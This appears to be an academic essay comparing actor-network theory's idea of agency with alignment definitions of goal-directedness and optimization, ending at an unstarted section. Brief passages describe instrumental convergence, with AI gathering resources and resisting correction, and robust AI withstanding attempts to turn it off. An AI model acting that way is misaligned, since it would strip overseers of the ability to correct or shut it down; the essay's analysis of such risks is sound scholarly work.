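# Actor-Network Theory and Optimization-Based Definitions of Agency

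## Two meanings of agency

A sociologist and an AI safety researcher could both say "ChatGPT is an agent" and mean different things. In actor-network theory (ANT), an approach in science and technology studies that describes events by tracing every participant, human or nonhuman, that affects them, the sentence means that ChatGPT makes a difference to what other participants do. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue, it usually means that ChatGPT steers toward goals. ChatGPT could be an agent in the first sense without being one in the second.

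Published papers disagree about whether ChatGPT is an agent. *Educators on the Frontline* (2025), a paper on chatbots in teaching, draws on ANT to argue that ChatGPT is "an active agent" in the classroom rather than a passive tool, because students turn to it before they turn to the teacher and work differently with one another. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", "devoid of (autonomous) agency". They still hold that language models significantly transform human agency, and that a person working with one can come closer to a shared intentional act than any earlier tool allowed. Accepting everything both papers report about what happens when people use ChatGPT therefore does not settle whether it is an agent.

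Alignment and governance researchers tend to mean something different by agency. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define AI agents as systems capable of complex "goal-directed action" in several domains with limited external control. They treat agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality), and they use these dimensions to profile the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car and two chatbots, one of them with tools.

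Some papers also combine the two vocabularies. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) applies ANT to groups of interacting "AI agents", adding the sociologists' meaning to a phrase that already carries the engineers' meaning. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) is more careful and calls the chatbot Claude an "actant", ANT's own term, because readers outside computer science hear a stronger claim in "agent". The caution is sensible, but the paper's explanation of the term is doubtful. It says that Bruno Latour, ANT's best-known author, uses "actant" for objects that cannot be the source of actions, but Latour denied that *any* actor is the source of its action. Elder-Vass's *Actor-network theory* quotes a passage in which Latour describes an actor as a target on which many other things converge, a description that applies to people as much as to chatbots.

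### A sociology with objects in it

ANT began in Paris. Latour and the sociologist Michel Callon first met in 1978, and in 1982 Callon secured Latour a post at the École des Mines, an engineering school (Akrich, Dijstelbloem and colleagues, *Drawing Bruno Together*, 2023). Madeleine Akrich, who had just graduated from the school as an engineer, joined the same research centre. The British sociologist John Law was another founder. His *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network* (1992) lists the group's publications from 1980 onward.

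Actor-network theorists complained that sociology left out objects. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), Latour compares sociologists to cosmologists who cannot find enough matter in the universe to balance their accounts. Sociologists look for social ties and moral rules strong enough to hold people together, but they always come up short because they count only the humans. Latour gives the example of trying to drive his car without a seat belt. A light flashes, an alarm sounds, and after twenty seconds he gives in. He asks whether the morality is in the driver or in the device that forced him to obey the law. John Law makes the same point with an overhead projector, which helps to make one person a lecturer and the others an audience by amplifying the lecturer and giving the students little chance to answer back.

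It is debatable how new this was. Elder-Vass, a critic, credits ANT with a leading role in bringing material objects back into social research, but calls it a "gross exaggeration" to suggest that all earlier social science had ignored them. The founders also did not mean to give people and projectors equal moral status. Law insists that treating them alike is "an analytical stance, not an ethical position".

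In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Latour dated the real start of the approach to three studies from the 1980s that included microbes, scallops, rocks and ships alongside people. One was Callon's study of scallops. *Actor-Network Theory* (Lezaun 2017) describes how a handful of marine biologists wanted to introduce scallop harvesting on the coast of Brittany, and how their success depended on sceptical colleagues as well as ocean currents, parasites and the behaviour of scallop larvae. Callon described all of these in the same terms. Using one vocabulary for the scientists and another for the larvae would have meant deciding in advance which of them could act.

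"Actor" was an awkward word for this purpose because it suggests a person, so Latour borrowed "actant" from the semiotician A. J. Greimas. According to *What can ANT still learn from semiotics?* (Mattozzi, 2019), the linguist Lucien Tesnière had coined the word, and Greimas combined Tesnière's grammar with Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian folktales to get a general syntax of narrative. The term is attractive because it lets someone describe an action without first deciding what sort of thing performs it. In a folktale, for example, a brother, a horse or a magic ring may rescue the hero.

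The term is useful because it asserts so little. Lezaun notes that Latour himself spoke of "the ridiculous poverty of the ANT vocabulary", and Akrich remembers the founders' concepts as descriptive tools, never as restrictive hypotheses. But borrowing from Greimas created a problem, because his method describes who does what *in a text*. Latour applied it to fifty years of scientific journals in a book on Louis Pasteur, and critics objected that he had gone from listing what the journals presented as acting to explaining how Pasteur actually rose to power.

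Outside texts, ANT needs a way to tell which things act. Latour's answer amounts to two conditions. The thing must make a difference to some other agent's action, and some trial must be able to detect that difference. A trial is any situation or comparison in which the difference leaves a trace. We can call these conditions the actant test, which the seat-belt alarm easily passes.

### Why alignment researchers ask about goals

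Irritated at having to behave well, Latour had his garage mechanics disconnect the device that kept him from driving without a seat belt. Nothing in the car then looked for another way to get him belted. The engineers, who still wanted drivers belted, did look for another way, and later brought out a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes.

Alignment researchers worry about AI systems that would behave like the engineers. The usual argument starts from instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. A capable system with an unintended goal might therefore gather resources and resist correction, even though no one had built in either behavior and the system didn't value them for their own sake.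 If one route to its goal were blocked, it would look for another.

The argument applies only if the goal is large enough in scale for extra resources to help and the system plans well enough to predict that they would. A calculator meets neither condition. Whether advanced AI will meet both is disputed, since developers might build it as a collection of narrow services or train it toward small, short-lived goals. Good performance does not show that a system has such a large-scale goal. Insects sustain complex colonies through evolved instincts, but this does not mean that any insect has the colony's success as its goal.

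Things without goals can do enormous harm, as asbestos did. But asbestos does not respond to being removed, and a safety officer who knows what it does to lungs knows most of what they need to plan for. If a system pursues a goal, the planner must also anticipate how it will respond to the plan. This is the reason for the interest in goal-directedness, the degree to which a goal that a system pursues explains or predicts its behaviour.

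Some computer scientists use "agent" more broadly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions from the field, and the oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. An ignition lock wired to a seat-belt sensor fits that definition but not a 2023 one from the same collection, which requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The worry about resources and resistance applies to systems of the kind the 2023 definition describes.

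### Agency as intentional action

Philosophers have a third meaning, older than either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception goes back to work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson around 1960. It explains action through intention. An agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely related to acting for a reason. The standard theory adds that a movement counts as an intentional action when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause it in the right way. Suppose you switch on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under the description "switching on the light". The lamp also helped alert the burglar, but it had no desires or beliefs, so under the standard theory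 it has no share in the agency.

ANT does not require an agent to have intentions. Law does not deny that people have an inner life, but he claims that thinking, writing and acting arise in networks that run through the body and beyond it. Without his computer, his books and his colleagues, he would not be a sociologist who writes papers. Requiring intention would bring back the division between people and things that ANT set out to suspend. In this respect, ANT is closer to a very broad sense of agency that the encyclopedia mentions and sets aside, in which agency is "virtually everywhere" because things everywhere bring about changes in one another.

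Alignment researchers keep more of the standard account. They speak freely of what a system wants or believes, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel trace part of the field's early work to the idea of an agent that deliberates and acts on reasons. But alignment researchers do not require an agent to have humanlike mental states. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a robot that crosses a room and carries out complex tasks there without humanlike beliefs about the room. This seems the right choice for safety purposes, because a system that reliably finds new routes to a goal can endanger the people in its way whether or not it counts as having desires.

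### Policies, utilities and interventions

A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. For example, a person may follow the policy "If the sky is grey, take an umbrella" for years without putting it into words.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a commuter caught in the rain gives 10 to arriving on time and dry, 6 to arriving on time and wet, and 0 to arriving late. Leaving now means arriving on time but wet, which is worth 6. Waiting for the rain to stop gives an even chance of arriving on time and dry or arriving late, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average. So the commuter leaves. The numbers are needed because a ranking of the three outcomes would not settle the choice. A neighbour who enjoys walking in the rain would leave at the same moment. Because different goals can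 lead to the same behaviour, it is hard to infer a system's goal from what it does.

An *intervention* is setting one variable from outside to see what else changes. Someone who wakes at seven every morning, just as the alarm clock rings, cannot tell from observation alone whether the clock wakes them. Setting the alarm to six for a week would help them find out.

ANT has an informal counterpart to the interventions that alignment researchers can use to test whether a system pursues a goal. In his essay on missing masses, Latour advises finding out what a nonhuman does by imagining what other people or things would have to do if it were absent. Without a door's hinge, for example, every visitor would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again. Latour only imagines this intervention, but mechanics carried out a real one when they disconnected his seat-belt alarm. An alignment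 researcher may similarly block the route a system has been taking and watch whether it finds another.

Proponents of both definitions can therefore test for agency by changing something and looking for a difference, but they look for different kinds of difference. This leaves two questions. The first is whether the definitions compete, so that accepting one is a reason to reject the other, or merely share a word. The second is whether an AI system's passing or failing the actant test can confirm or refute the claim that it pursues goals.

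## How the actant test works

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour defines an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". His everyday examples include kettles that boil water, knives that cut meat and soap that takes the dirt away. He calls an actor an actant if nobody has yet described it as a particular sort of thing.

The actant test turns this definition into two questions, one about a difference to "some other agent's action" and one about "some trial" that can detect it. Latour does not set out a procedure, but his examples follow one:

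1. Someone gives an account of an action and names a candidate participant.
2. The analyst compares the action with the candidate and without it.
3. The analyst looks for a trial in which the difference leaves a trace.
4. If a trial shows one, the analyst enters the candidate in the account as an actant.

### From an account to an actant

The test starts with an account because, for Latour, a claim that something acts is empty until someone says what it changed, from what into what, and how anyone could tell. The account does not have to be speech, but it must specify the action, because whether something makes a difference can depend on which action is meant. A hammer, for example, makes a difference to driving a nail but usually not to sweeping up afterwards.

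One of Latour's own examples compares hitting a nail with a hammer and hitting it without one. The carpenter's intention and the nail stay the same, but a carpenter with no hammer has to look for a stone or change the plan and use screws, so the course of action is different. Latour challenges doubters to maintain "with a straight face" that nothing important has changed, and he makes the same comparison for kettles, baskets, clothes, inventory lists and a company's bookkeeping.

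A speed bump is also on the list, and a few pages later Latour compares it with a road sign. One driver slows down near a school on seeing a yellow 30 MPH sign. Another slows down to protect the car's suspension from a speed bump. Latour credits the first driver with a rare altruism and the second with a very common selfishness. He says the difference between them is both big and small. One driver obeyed a moral rule and the other a slab of concrete, but both obeyed something that road designers had put there. The sign and the bump both pass the test. If a radar gun recorded the same drop in speed at each, that would be enough evidence to show that both pass, but it wouldn't distinguish the two drivers.

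The result also depends on the comparison. If a sign already stands by the road, the fair comparison for the bump is a road with the sign and no bump. If every driver already slowed down for the sign, adding the bump would not change their speeds, and an analyst who measured only speed would not count the bump as an actant. An analyst who asked drivers why they had braked might well count it. Latour's wording leaves open which comparison to use and what to measure, so two careful people could apply the test to the same road and disagree.

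### Finding a trial

Latour says that the television remote control has helped to turn people into couch potatoes, and in a footnote he invites readers to test this by throwing theirs away and seeing how long they spend walking between the couch and the set. The effects of most objects are harder to observe. Builders talk while they put up a brick wall, but once it stands, nobody has any reason to mention it, and people notice it less the better it works.

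Latour therefore lists occasions on which an object's part in an action is easier to see. Analysts can watch an innovation while engineers are still arguing over the plans. They can follow people faced with an unfamiliar tool, such as an archaeologist examining an implement or a customer using an assembly manual. They can also study accidents. When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas, what had looked like a single machine turned out to involve many people and parts, which an official inquiry set out to trace. For objects that people have long since stopped noticing, historians can use archives to study the period when the design was still unsettled. When none of these methods works, Latour recommends fiction, including thought experiments and counterfactual history.

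These occasions do not provide equally good evidence. After a breakdown, the analyst can observe what happens without the object, although the comparison is messy because a shuttle rarely fails in only one respect. With fiction, someone who imagines the road without its bump has to supply the drivers' behavior from what they already believe about drivers, so they may recall a difference they had overlooked but can hardly discover one they would not have expected. Latour offers his list to researchers who are short of material and does not rank its items as evidence, so anyone who wants to use the test to settle a dispute would have to rank them.

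### What a yes leaves open

An object can pass the test without determining what happened. A basket, for example, does not cause people to fetch provisions. Latour says there are "many metaphysical shades" between full causality and nonexistence. A thing might allow an action, encourage it, suggest it, block it or make it possible. The hammer makes driving the nail possible, and the speed bump discourages speeding without preventing it. In another of Latour's examples, a barbed-wire fence keeps sheep in a field more persistently than the shepherd's dog does.

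In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett admires this as a vocabulary for "multiple modes and degrees of effectivity". The verbs do describe different modes, but degrees are harder to find, because there is no scale and no rule for deciding when a thing has influenced an action and when it has merely suggested it. Latour had already admitted something similar in an earlier essay, *On actor-network theory* (1998). He grants there that ANT is completely indifferent to providing a model of human competence, and toward the end he calls it "an extremely bad tool for differentiating associations", one that gives a black-and-white picture where a colored one is wanted. The test itself gives only a yes or a no about one episode, and the person writing the description supplies any differences of degree.

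Some writers go further and drop causation. *Actor-network theory and ethnography*, a paper on research in medical education, gives the example of a thermometer, which does not diagnose a fever on its own. The diagnosis also depends on the patient, the battery, someone's knowledge of normal temperatures and much else. The paper concludes that agency here is "something other than causal". That does not follow, because if removing the thermometer would change the diagnosis, the thermometer is one of its causes.

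Latour gives some support to the noncausal reading in a footnote, where he writes that causes and effects are only a retrospective way of interpreting events. He argues that the sun was not the cause of the lily before lilies had photosynthesis. But this argument is about when something becomes a cause, and it does not affect the comparison of "with" and "without". It seems better to read him as denying that objects fully determine actions, which is what his examples show.

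### One actant, several descriptions

The test also leaves open what sort of thing the actant is. Latour calls the step of giving it a shape *figuration*. He describes what he says is the same actant in four ways: as a structural trait (imperialism strives for unilateralism), a corporate body (the United States wishes to leave the UN), an individual (George W. Bush wishes to leave the UN), and a loose collection of people (many army officers and two dozen neoconservative leaders want to leave it). He insists that none of these is more concrete or more realistic than the others. Saying that a culture forbids having children out of wedlock takes as much figuration as saying that one's future mother-in-law wants a wedding.

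This is useful advice for a sociologist who is tempted to assume that individuals are real and institutions are not. It is less convincing as a claim that the four sentences describe *one* actant, because the test itself could in principle tell them apart. If the pressure to leave the UN would continue without Bush, as long as the officers and neoconservative leaders remained, then the third sentence named something that made little difference and the fourth named something that made a lot. The sentences look more like rival explanations than descriptions of the same thing. Latour could reply that his job is to record such disputes and that the people involved have to settle them. This is a reasonable division of labor, but it means that the test may show that something made a difference before anyone knows what that thing was. Someone who finds that ChatGPT changed how a class worked still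 has to decide whether the actant was the model, the company that runs it or the teacher who allowed it.

### Mediators and intermediaries

Most of the analysis in Latour's book relies on another distinction, between intermediaries and mediators. An *intermediary* carries a meaning or a force without changing it, so "defining its inputs is enough to define its outputs". A *mediator* changes what it carries, so its input is never a good guide to its output. Complexity does not determine which of the two something is. A computer that works properly is a complicated intermediary, whereas an ordinary conversation can be a long chain of mediators in which opinions and moods change at every step. Something can also switch from one to the other. The computer becomes a mediator when it breaks down, and an eminent academic panel becomes an intermediary if it only approves a decision made elsewhere.

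Clothing illustrates the difference between intermediaries and mediators. A sociologist may say that silk expresses high status and nylon low status. If the fabrics are intermediaries, the status difference already existed and would have been expressed some other way without them. If they are mediators, their feel, color and sheen helped to create the difference, which might not exist without them. Latour thinks that sociologists assume too many intermediaries, and he judges an ANT study by whether it increases the share of mediators in the account.

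Latour makes a similar point about puppets. Puppeteers report that their marionettes suggest movements they would never have thought of, even though a hand moving a puppet's arm by strings should be the simplest case of direct causation. Latour concludes that one thing can prompt another to act without determining in advance what it will do, not that the puppets control the puppeteers.

It is unclear whether an intermediary passes the actant test. A telephone cable that transmits a voice perfectly seems to pass, because without it there is no call, so it makes a difference to what the callers do. But the cable alters nothing that passes through it, and elsewhere in the book Latour describes intermediaries as passive things that do nothing on their own. In an imagined dialogue between a professor and a doctoral student, the professor goes further and says that an actor is "exactly what is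 not substitutable". By that standard, a thing is only a placeholder if anything else in its position would have done the same.

The book contains a weak test and a strong one. The weak test is whether the action would have gone differently with *nothing* in the hammer's place, and almost everything in a workshop passes it. The actant test's two questions state this weak version. The strong test is whether the action would have gone differently with something else in the hammer's place. A mass-produced hammer may fail it, because the carpenter may have another just like it in the van. The professor allows that standardization can make one actor interchangeable with another, but adds that this takes a further actor.

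Whether something is a mediator or an intermediary depends partly on who is predicting, since the distinction rests on how well its input predicts its output. A road engineer with years of measurements may know almost exactly what a new speed bump will do to traffic. For residents who did not foresee that drivers would speed up again between the bumps, the same bump is a mediator. Latour describes uncertainty about how entities behave, and says there is no way to decide whether uncertainty about the origin of an action lies in the analyst or in the actor. That may be good reason for a sociologist to keep looking, but it is a weakness in a test meant to measure something about the object.

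### Effects and attributions

Before he defined the actant by its effects, Latour described it in his earlier essay as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others", and added that anything can be one if it is "granted to be the source of an action". This wording probably predates the essay's publication by some time, since he wrote a closely related article, *The Trouble with Actor-Network Theory* (1996), in 1990.

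The 2005 questions concern what a thing changes. Under the earlier wording, a thing also qualifies if people credit it with action, whether or not it changed anything. That wording comes from the study of stories, where the difference hardly ever arises because a magic ring in a folktale has exactly the powers that the tale gives it. Outside stories, what people credit a thing with doing can differ from what it does.

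Suppose a manager has already decided whom to dismiss but tells the staff that a computer program picked the names, and they believe it. Under the attribution wording, the program is an actant because everyone grants it to be the source of the dismissals. Under the 2005 wording, it is not an actant in the choice of names, because the list would have been the same without it, though it may be one in the staff's reaction if they would have protested against a human decision. Conversely, suppose a faulty heater leaks carbon monoxide into a house, and the family blame their headaches and short tempers on overwork. The gas is an actant under the 2005 wording because it changes what they do all winter, but not under the attribution wording, because nobody grants it to be the source of any of this.

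One way to reconcile the wordings is to use someone's attribution to identify a candidate and a trial to show whether the candidate made a difference. The four steps above fit this reading, and so does Latour's insistence that accounts and trials go together. But he does not always follow it. When a pilgrim says that the Virgin Mary called her to a monastery, he advises the sociologist to resist, for as long as possible, replacing the Virgin with something more respectable, such as a delusion or a pretext. He does not ask what the pilgrim would have done without the call. A researcher could compare pilgrims who report such a call with neighbors who do not, but that would measure the effect of *believing* in it. In this case, the Virgin counts as an actant on the pilgrim's attribution alone.

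A third version appears in a 1997 talk, *On Recalling ANT* (1998), where Latour says that "actantiality" is what provides actants with their actions, intentions and morality, rather than what an actor does. This moves attention from the actor to whatever equips it. It also helps with an apparent contradiction, since Latour denied in 2005 that any actor is the source of its action. People can *grant* that something is the source of an action and be wrong, or at least leave a great deal out.

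### "Some other agent"

The first of the two questions, whether a thing makes a difference to the action of some other *agent*, is flawed because nobody can answer it without having already identified an agent. The hammer qualifies because it changes what the carpenter does, but the carpenter has to qualify as well. If carpenters qualify because they affect customers, then the customers need to qualify too.

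Under the actant test, x is an agent if and only if x makes a detectable difference to what some other agent y does. Suppose two marbles knock into each other, with nothing else around. If neither is an agent, then neither affects another agent, so the definition is satisfied. It is also satisfied if both are agents, because each then affects another agent. The definition rules out only the case in which one marble is an agent and the other is not. More generally, any world satisfies the definition if nothing in it is an agent.

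There are two obvious ways to remove the circularity. One is to start from agents whom everybody accepts, presumably people, and add whatever affects them. Sociologists do this in practice, since they usually begin with a course of action that matters to somebody. But this makes the agency of hammers depend on the agency of humans, which is odd in a theory meant to leave open who can act. The other is to use Latour's definition of an actor, which avoids the circle because it mentions only a modified "state of affairs". Under that definition, however, a meteorite that makes a crater on an uninhabited planet is an actor. These repairs matter to anyone who wants the test to define an agent, but much less to someone who uses it as advice on where to look.

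### Agencies that leave no trace

The second question, about trials, excludes any supposed agency that makes no difference and leaves no trace. Such an agency, Latour writes, "is not an agency. Period." He is criticizing colleagues who explain events by social forces that nobody has observed. Claiming without proof that a hidden actor must be at work is, in his words, "conspiracy theory, not social theory". But he does not object to natural scientists who posit unseen entities to account for the finest details of what they do see.

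How strict the ban is depends on whether "Is there some trial" means that a trial could detect the difference or that one already has. On the first reading, the carbon monoxide counts as an actant all winter. On the second, it becomes one on the day someone buys a detector, although the family had been ill for months. The text supports both readings. Latour says at one point that objects that produce no trace are "no longer actors", but on the next page he says that when objects recede from view, this "does not mean they stop acting".

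The first reading is better because the second confuses having no evidence that something acts with having evidence that it does not. The confusion makes little difference to an ethnographer, who could not have included an untraceable participant in the report anyway, but it could matter a great deal to a safety researcher. If software has been nudging its users' decisions unnoticed, the researcher needs to be able to say afterwards that it had been doing so all along.

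### A minimal kind of agency

Latour did not want the test used alone. His claim about objects is one of five "sources of uncertainty" in the book. It comes after one about groups, which people constantly have to make and remake, and one about action, which always involves more participants than the obvious one. In a footnote he warns that without those two, ANT becomes "a rather silly argument about the causal agency of technical objects". He calls this a return to technical determinism, the view that tools determine how people live.

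The speed bump example shows what he wants to avoid. Taken alone, the test establishes only that concrete slows cars. With the rest of the theory, the analyst starts from that finding and has to ask who wanted the bump, who designed it, which residents complained about traffic and how their complaints turned them into a group. Anyone who applies the two questions to an AI system and stops once the answer is yes makes the mistake the footnote warns against.

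Sayes (2013), in *Actor–Network Theory and methodology*, surveyed the statements of ANT's leading figures and found several meanings in the claim that nonhumans have agency, which David Banks summarizes in a review for The Society Pages. Nonhumans are a condition of human society, because they make relationships last beyond the moment. They are mediators, which alter the groups they enter and change as they circulate. They belong to moral and political associations, by which Sayes means that more than logic, norms and the threat of punishment shapes moral choice, not that nonhumans have morals or a will. And they gather together actors from different times and places, so that all action is shared.

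A single object can have all of these roles. The speed bump keeps a limit in force when no police officer is present. It changes the driver's reason for slowing down. It is part of how a town looks after its children. It also lets a committee that met ten years ago affect a driver tonight. Latour's discussion of baboons explains why the first role matters so much to him. Baboons have little besides social skill to maintain their relationships, so they have to keep repairing them, while humans also have walls, fences and written records.

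These senses share only what Sayes calls a "minimal conception of agency", which covers whatever "makes or promotes a difference in another entity or in a network". The phrase "another entity" removes the circularity, because the thing affected no longer has to be an agent. It also removes the last restriction on what can qualify.

Sayes defends such a broad test by arguing that ANT is primarily a method. Researchers using it don't decide beforehand which things will matter, but find out case by case how much each one did. Frederik Vejlin, who did fieldwork in Japanese robotics laboratories, reports that other proponents offer the same defense. They say that treating people and things alike is a baseline for inquiry and makes no substantial claim about what they are. Latour had said much the same in his earlier essay, where he writes that ANT is "not a theory of action" and compares it to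 cartography. A mapmaker can use longitude and latitude to record a coastline of any shape, but the system is not a theory of what shape coastlines have.

*A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT* (2014), a one-sentence notice on Latour's website, describes Sayes's article as "very balanced and extremely interesting". The notice does not endorse the article point by point, but Latour probably would not have praised it this way if he thought it understated his central claim.

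Sayes argues in the article that ANT, as a method, cannot provide a general account of how humans, nonhumans and their associations differ across times and places. Banks still thought him too lenient, and complained that he had left out critics who say ANT cannot expose domination. In his reply to the review at The Society Pages, Sayes pointed to a related objection he had made in the article, that ANT makes it impossible to ask which individuals and groups should be held responsible for a moral or political arrangement. If a cyclist falls on a badly built speed bump, the test puts the cyclist, the bump, the contractor and the town council on the same list, and does not help a court decide which of them is responsible.

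## Optimization as movement toward a target

If a road crew digs up a speed bump, the bump can't replace itself, but the council that ordered it may well order another. The actant test counts both as actants because both make a difference to drivers. Unlike the bump, the council keeps steering the road toward the same result, and some alignment researchers have tried to define this difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, measures optimization by how unlikely the result was. Alex Flint, who works on the foundations of alignment, asks whether a system would still reach the result if someone interfered along the way.

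### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky, in *Optimization* (2008), suggested the measure, and he set it out more fully a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of saying how large a set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting them will do. One finds the share of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm:

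optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a city has 1,024 flats to let and Ana gets the one she likes best. Only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, and 1,024 is 2^10, so her search scores 10 bits. If she had got her fourth choice, the share would be 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, and her search would score 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because these shares quickly become tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

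The score depends heavily on the preference ranking and the list of possible outcomes. Ana's brother hates stairs and ranks the same flat 512th, so by his ranking her search scored 1 bit. If the list also included 1,024 flats in the next town, none of which Ana liked better, she would score 11 bits by her own ranking without having done anything differently.

Counting also treats every flat as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a version that replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the agent had not acted or had taken some default action. If the letting agency would have offered Ana her favorite flat one time in four anyway, getting it counts as only 2 bits of optimization.

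The default probability helps with an example from a reader's comment on that post. Suppose there are two equally easy buttons to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that gives you a taco. Measured against all possible worlds, pressing the first button counts as vastly more optimization. If the default is a random press, the best world has a probability of one half, so reaching it takes 1 bit of optimization. But someone has to supply the default, and the reader thought that finding the right one was more or less the entire problem.

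The ranking also needs a basis. If someone flips a coin thirty times and then claims that some mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, that mind scores 30 bits on this measure. Yudkowsky answers that positing a goal is justified only if it makes later observations shorter to describe. We don't need to attribute a goal to a coin that always lands heads, since "it always lands heads" is already a short description. Goals become useful when we can't predict a system's steps but can predict where it will end up. Yudkowsky accepts that this depends on who is predicting, and that a powerful enough mind might not need to attribute goals to people.

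Finally, a ranking does not record how much better one outcome is than another. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses numerical values instead and treats optimizing power as an adjustable parameter. In an example with four states, the states keep their initial probabilities when the parameter is 0. At 1, the two more valuable states become more likely and the other two less likely. At 10, only the most valuable state becomes more likely.

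### Flint's optimizing systems

Yudkowsky's measure applies to an outcome that has already happened. Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), starts instead from a computer program that calculates the square root of two. The program repeatedly moves a guess, x, slightly downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which falls to zero where x is the square root of two. The first step from a guess of 1 leads to 1.004. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

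Flint describes cases like this in four terms:

- The *configuration space* contains every state that the whole system could be in. In this case these are the physical states of the computer, including every value of the guess.
- The *target set* contains the states toward which the system tends to move, here those in which the guess equals the square root of two.
- The *basin of attraction* contains the states from which it will move there.
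- A *perturbation* is a change to the system while it is running, such as overwriting the guess.

An optimizing system tends to move from anywhere in its basin into a much smaller target set, and it continues to do so after perturbations. Flint's program for computing the square root of two fails from some starting numbers, although he writes that it can start from any number. A guess of −1 leads to *minus* the square root of two, and from 100 the first step overshoots to about −3,899, after which the guesses keep getting worse. He does stress, however, that every basin has an edge and that a system dies when it crosses that edge.

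He grades optimizing systems in three ways. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far the system can be separated into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets.

A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the valley, even if someone moves or pushes it along the way, but not if someone blocks it with a barrier or turns it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The system is now more robust because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, but it also has a new weakness, since one altered bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot. Another small change might make the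 robot carry the ball to the *highest* point instead, which no microscopic change to a plain valley would do.

A tree is far more robust. Its target set contains all the arrangements of a full-grown tree, and its basin runs from a seed in fertile soil to a tree of any size. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but not its tendency to grow to full size, and some trees cut at the base will sprout a new trunk. Retargeting a tree is hard because it would require altering the genes in all its cells at once. Flint also cannot find a part of the tree that does the optimizing. Even DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to the DNA of a few cells will hardly affect the tree.

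Flint imagines builders constructing a house in a sealed chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If an intruder knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again. The target set contains the arrangements in which a house matches the blueprint. The basin contains the arrangements with living builders and usable materials, so an intruder who burned the timber would push the system out of it. The system also seems easy to retarget, because a few new lines on the blueprint would produce a different house.

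Many things fail the test. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they will all probably come to rest somewhere else. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in the new one.

Flint's definition doesn't require separating the builders from the bricks or dividing up a tree, though the builders are easier to separate. He asks where the whole arrangement tends to go. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person could not earn any without it. Flint replies that this is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, the liver is necessary to it, and there may be no further fact about which part is "the optimizer".

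Like researchers in actor-network theory (ANT), Flint starts from an arrangement of many participants and distrusts the search for a single source of action. But Latour would list the liver as an actant, whereas Flint declines to classify it. Flint also has to decide at the start what belongs to the system, while an ANT researcher expects to find that out during the study.

### Adding an object to an environment

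People who build AI systems need to talk about one object at a time. In a comment on Flint's essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, proposed a way to do this while keeping the definition. He defines a task as an environment and a target set. An object *solves* the task if adding it to the environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for that target.

Suppose the target is a vase on a shelf. Without a robot in the room, the vase stays wherever the last visitor left it. A suitable robot moves the vase to the shelf from wherever it started, and returns it if a visitor moves it. The robot therefore solves the task. Its performance depends on how quickly it gets the vase to the shelf and how much interference it can withstand. Its generality depends on how many tasks it could solve.

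Latour compared driving a nail with a hammer and without one. Shah proposes the same kind of comparison but adds a target. A cat that keeps knocking the vase over makes a difference to what the visitors do, so it passes the actant test, but it doesn't solve the task of keeping the vase on the shelf.

Shah noticed that his proposal is too broad. It would count an accounting program as an optimizing AI, because the program and its user together form an optimizing system for correct accounts. He suggested requiring the system to withstand changes in the user's behavior. That would probably exclude the accounting program, which is of little use if the user stops entering receipts.

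The wording also misses objects that strengthen an existing optimizing system. A ball in a valley is already an optimizing system, so adding Flint's robot doesn't turn it into one, even though the robot makes it much harder to keep the ball from reaching the bottom. It would be better to ask how much an object increases the system's robustness or speed. Flint suggested something similar in his reply to Shah, describing an aligned AI as one that leaves a person's target unchanged but alters how fast or how robustly the person reaches it.

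Shah used the proposal to restate the worry about AI. As AI systems become more general and robust, the perturbations they can withstand may come to include attempts to turn them off. This argument does not require looking inside the system for a goal. Shah thought the drawback was that the framework has no place for what a system is *trying* to do, which is what some researchers want to align.

### Do all attractors optimize?

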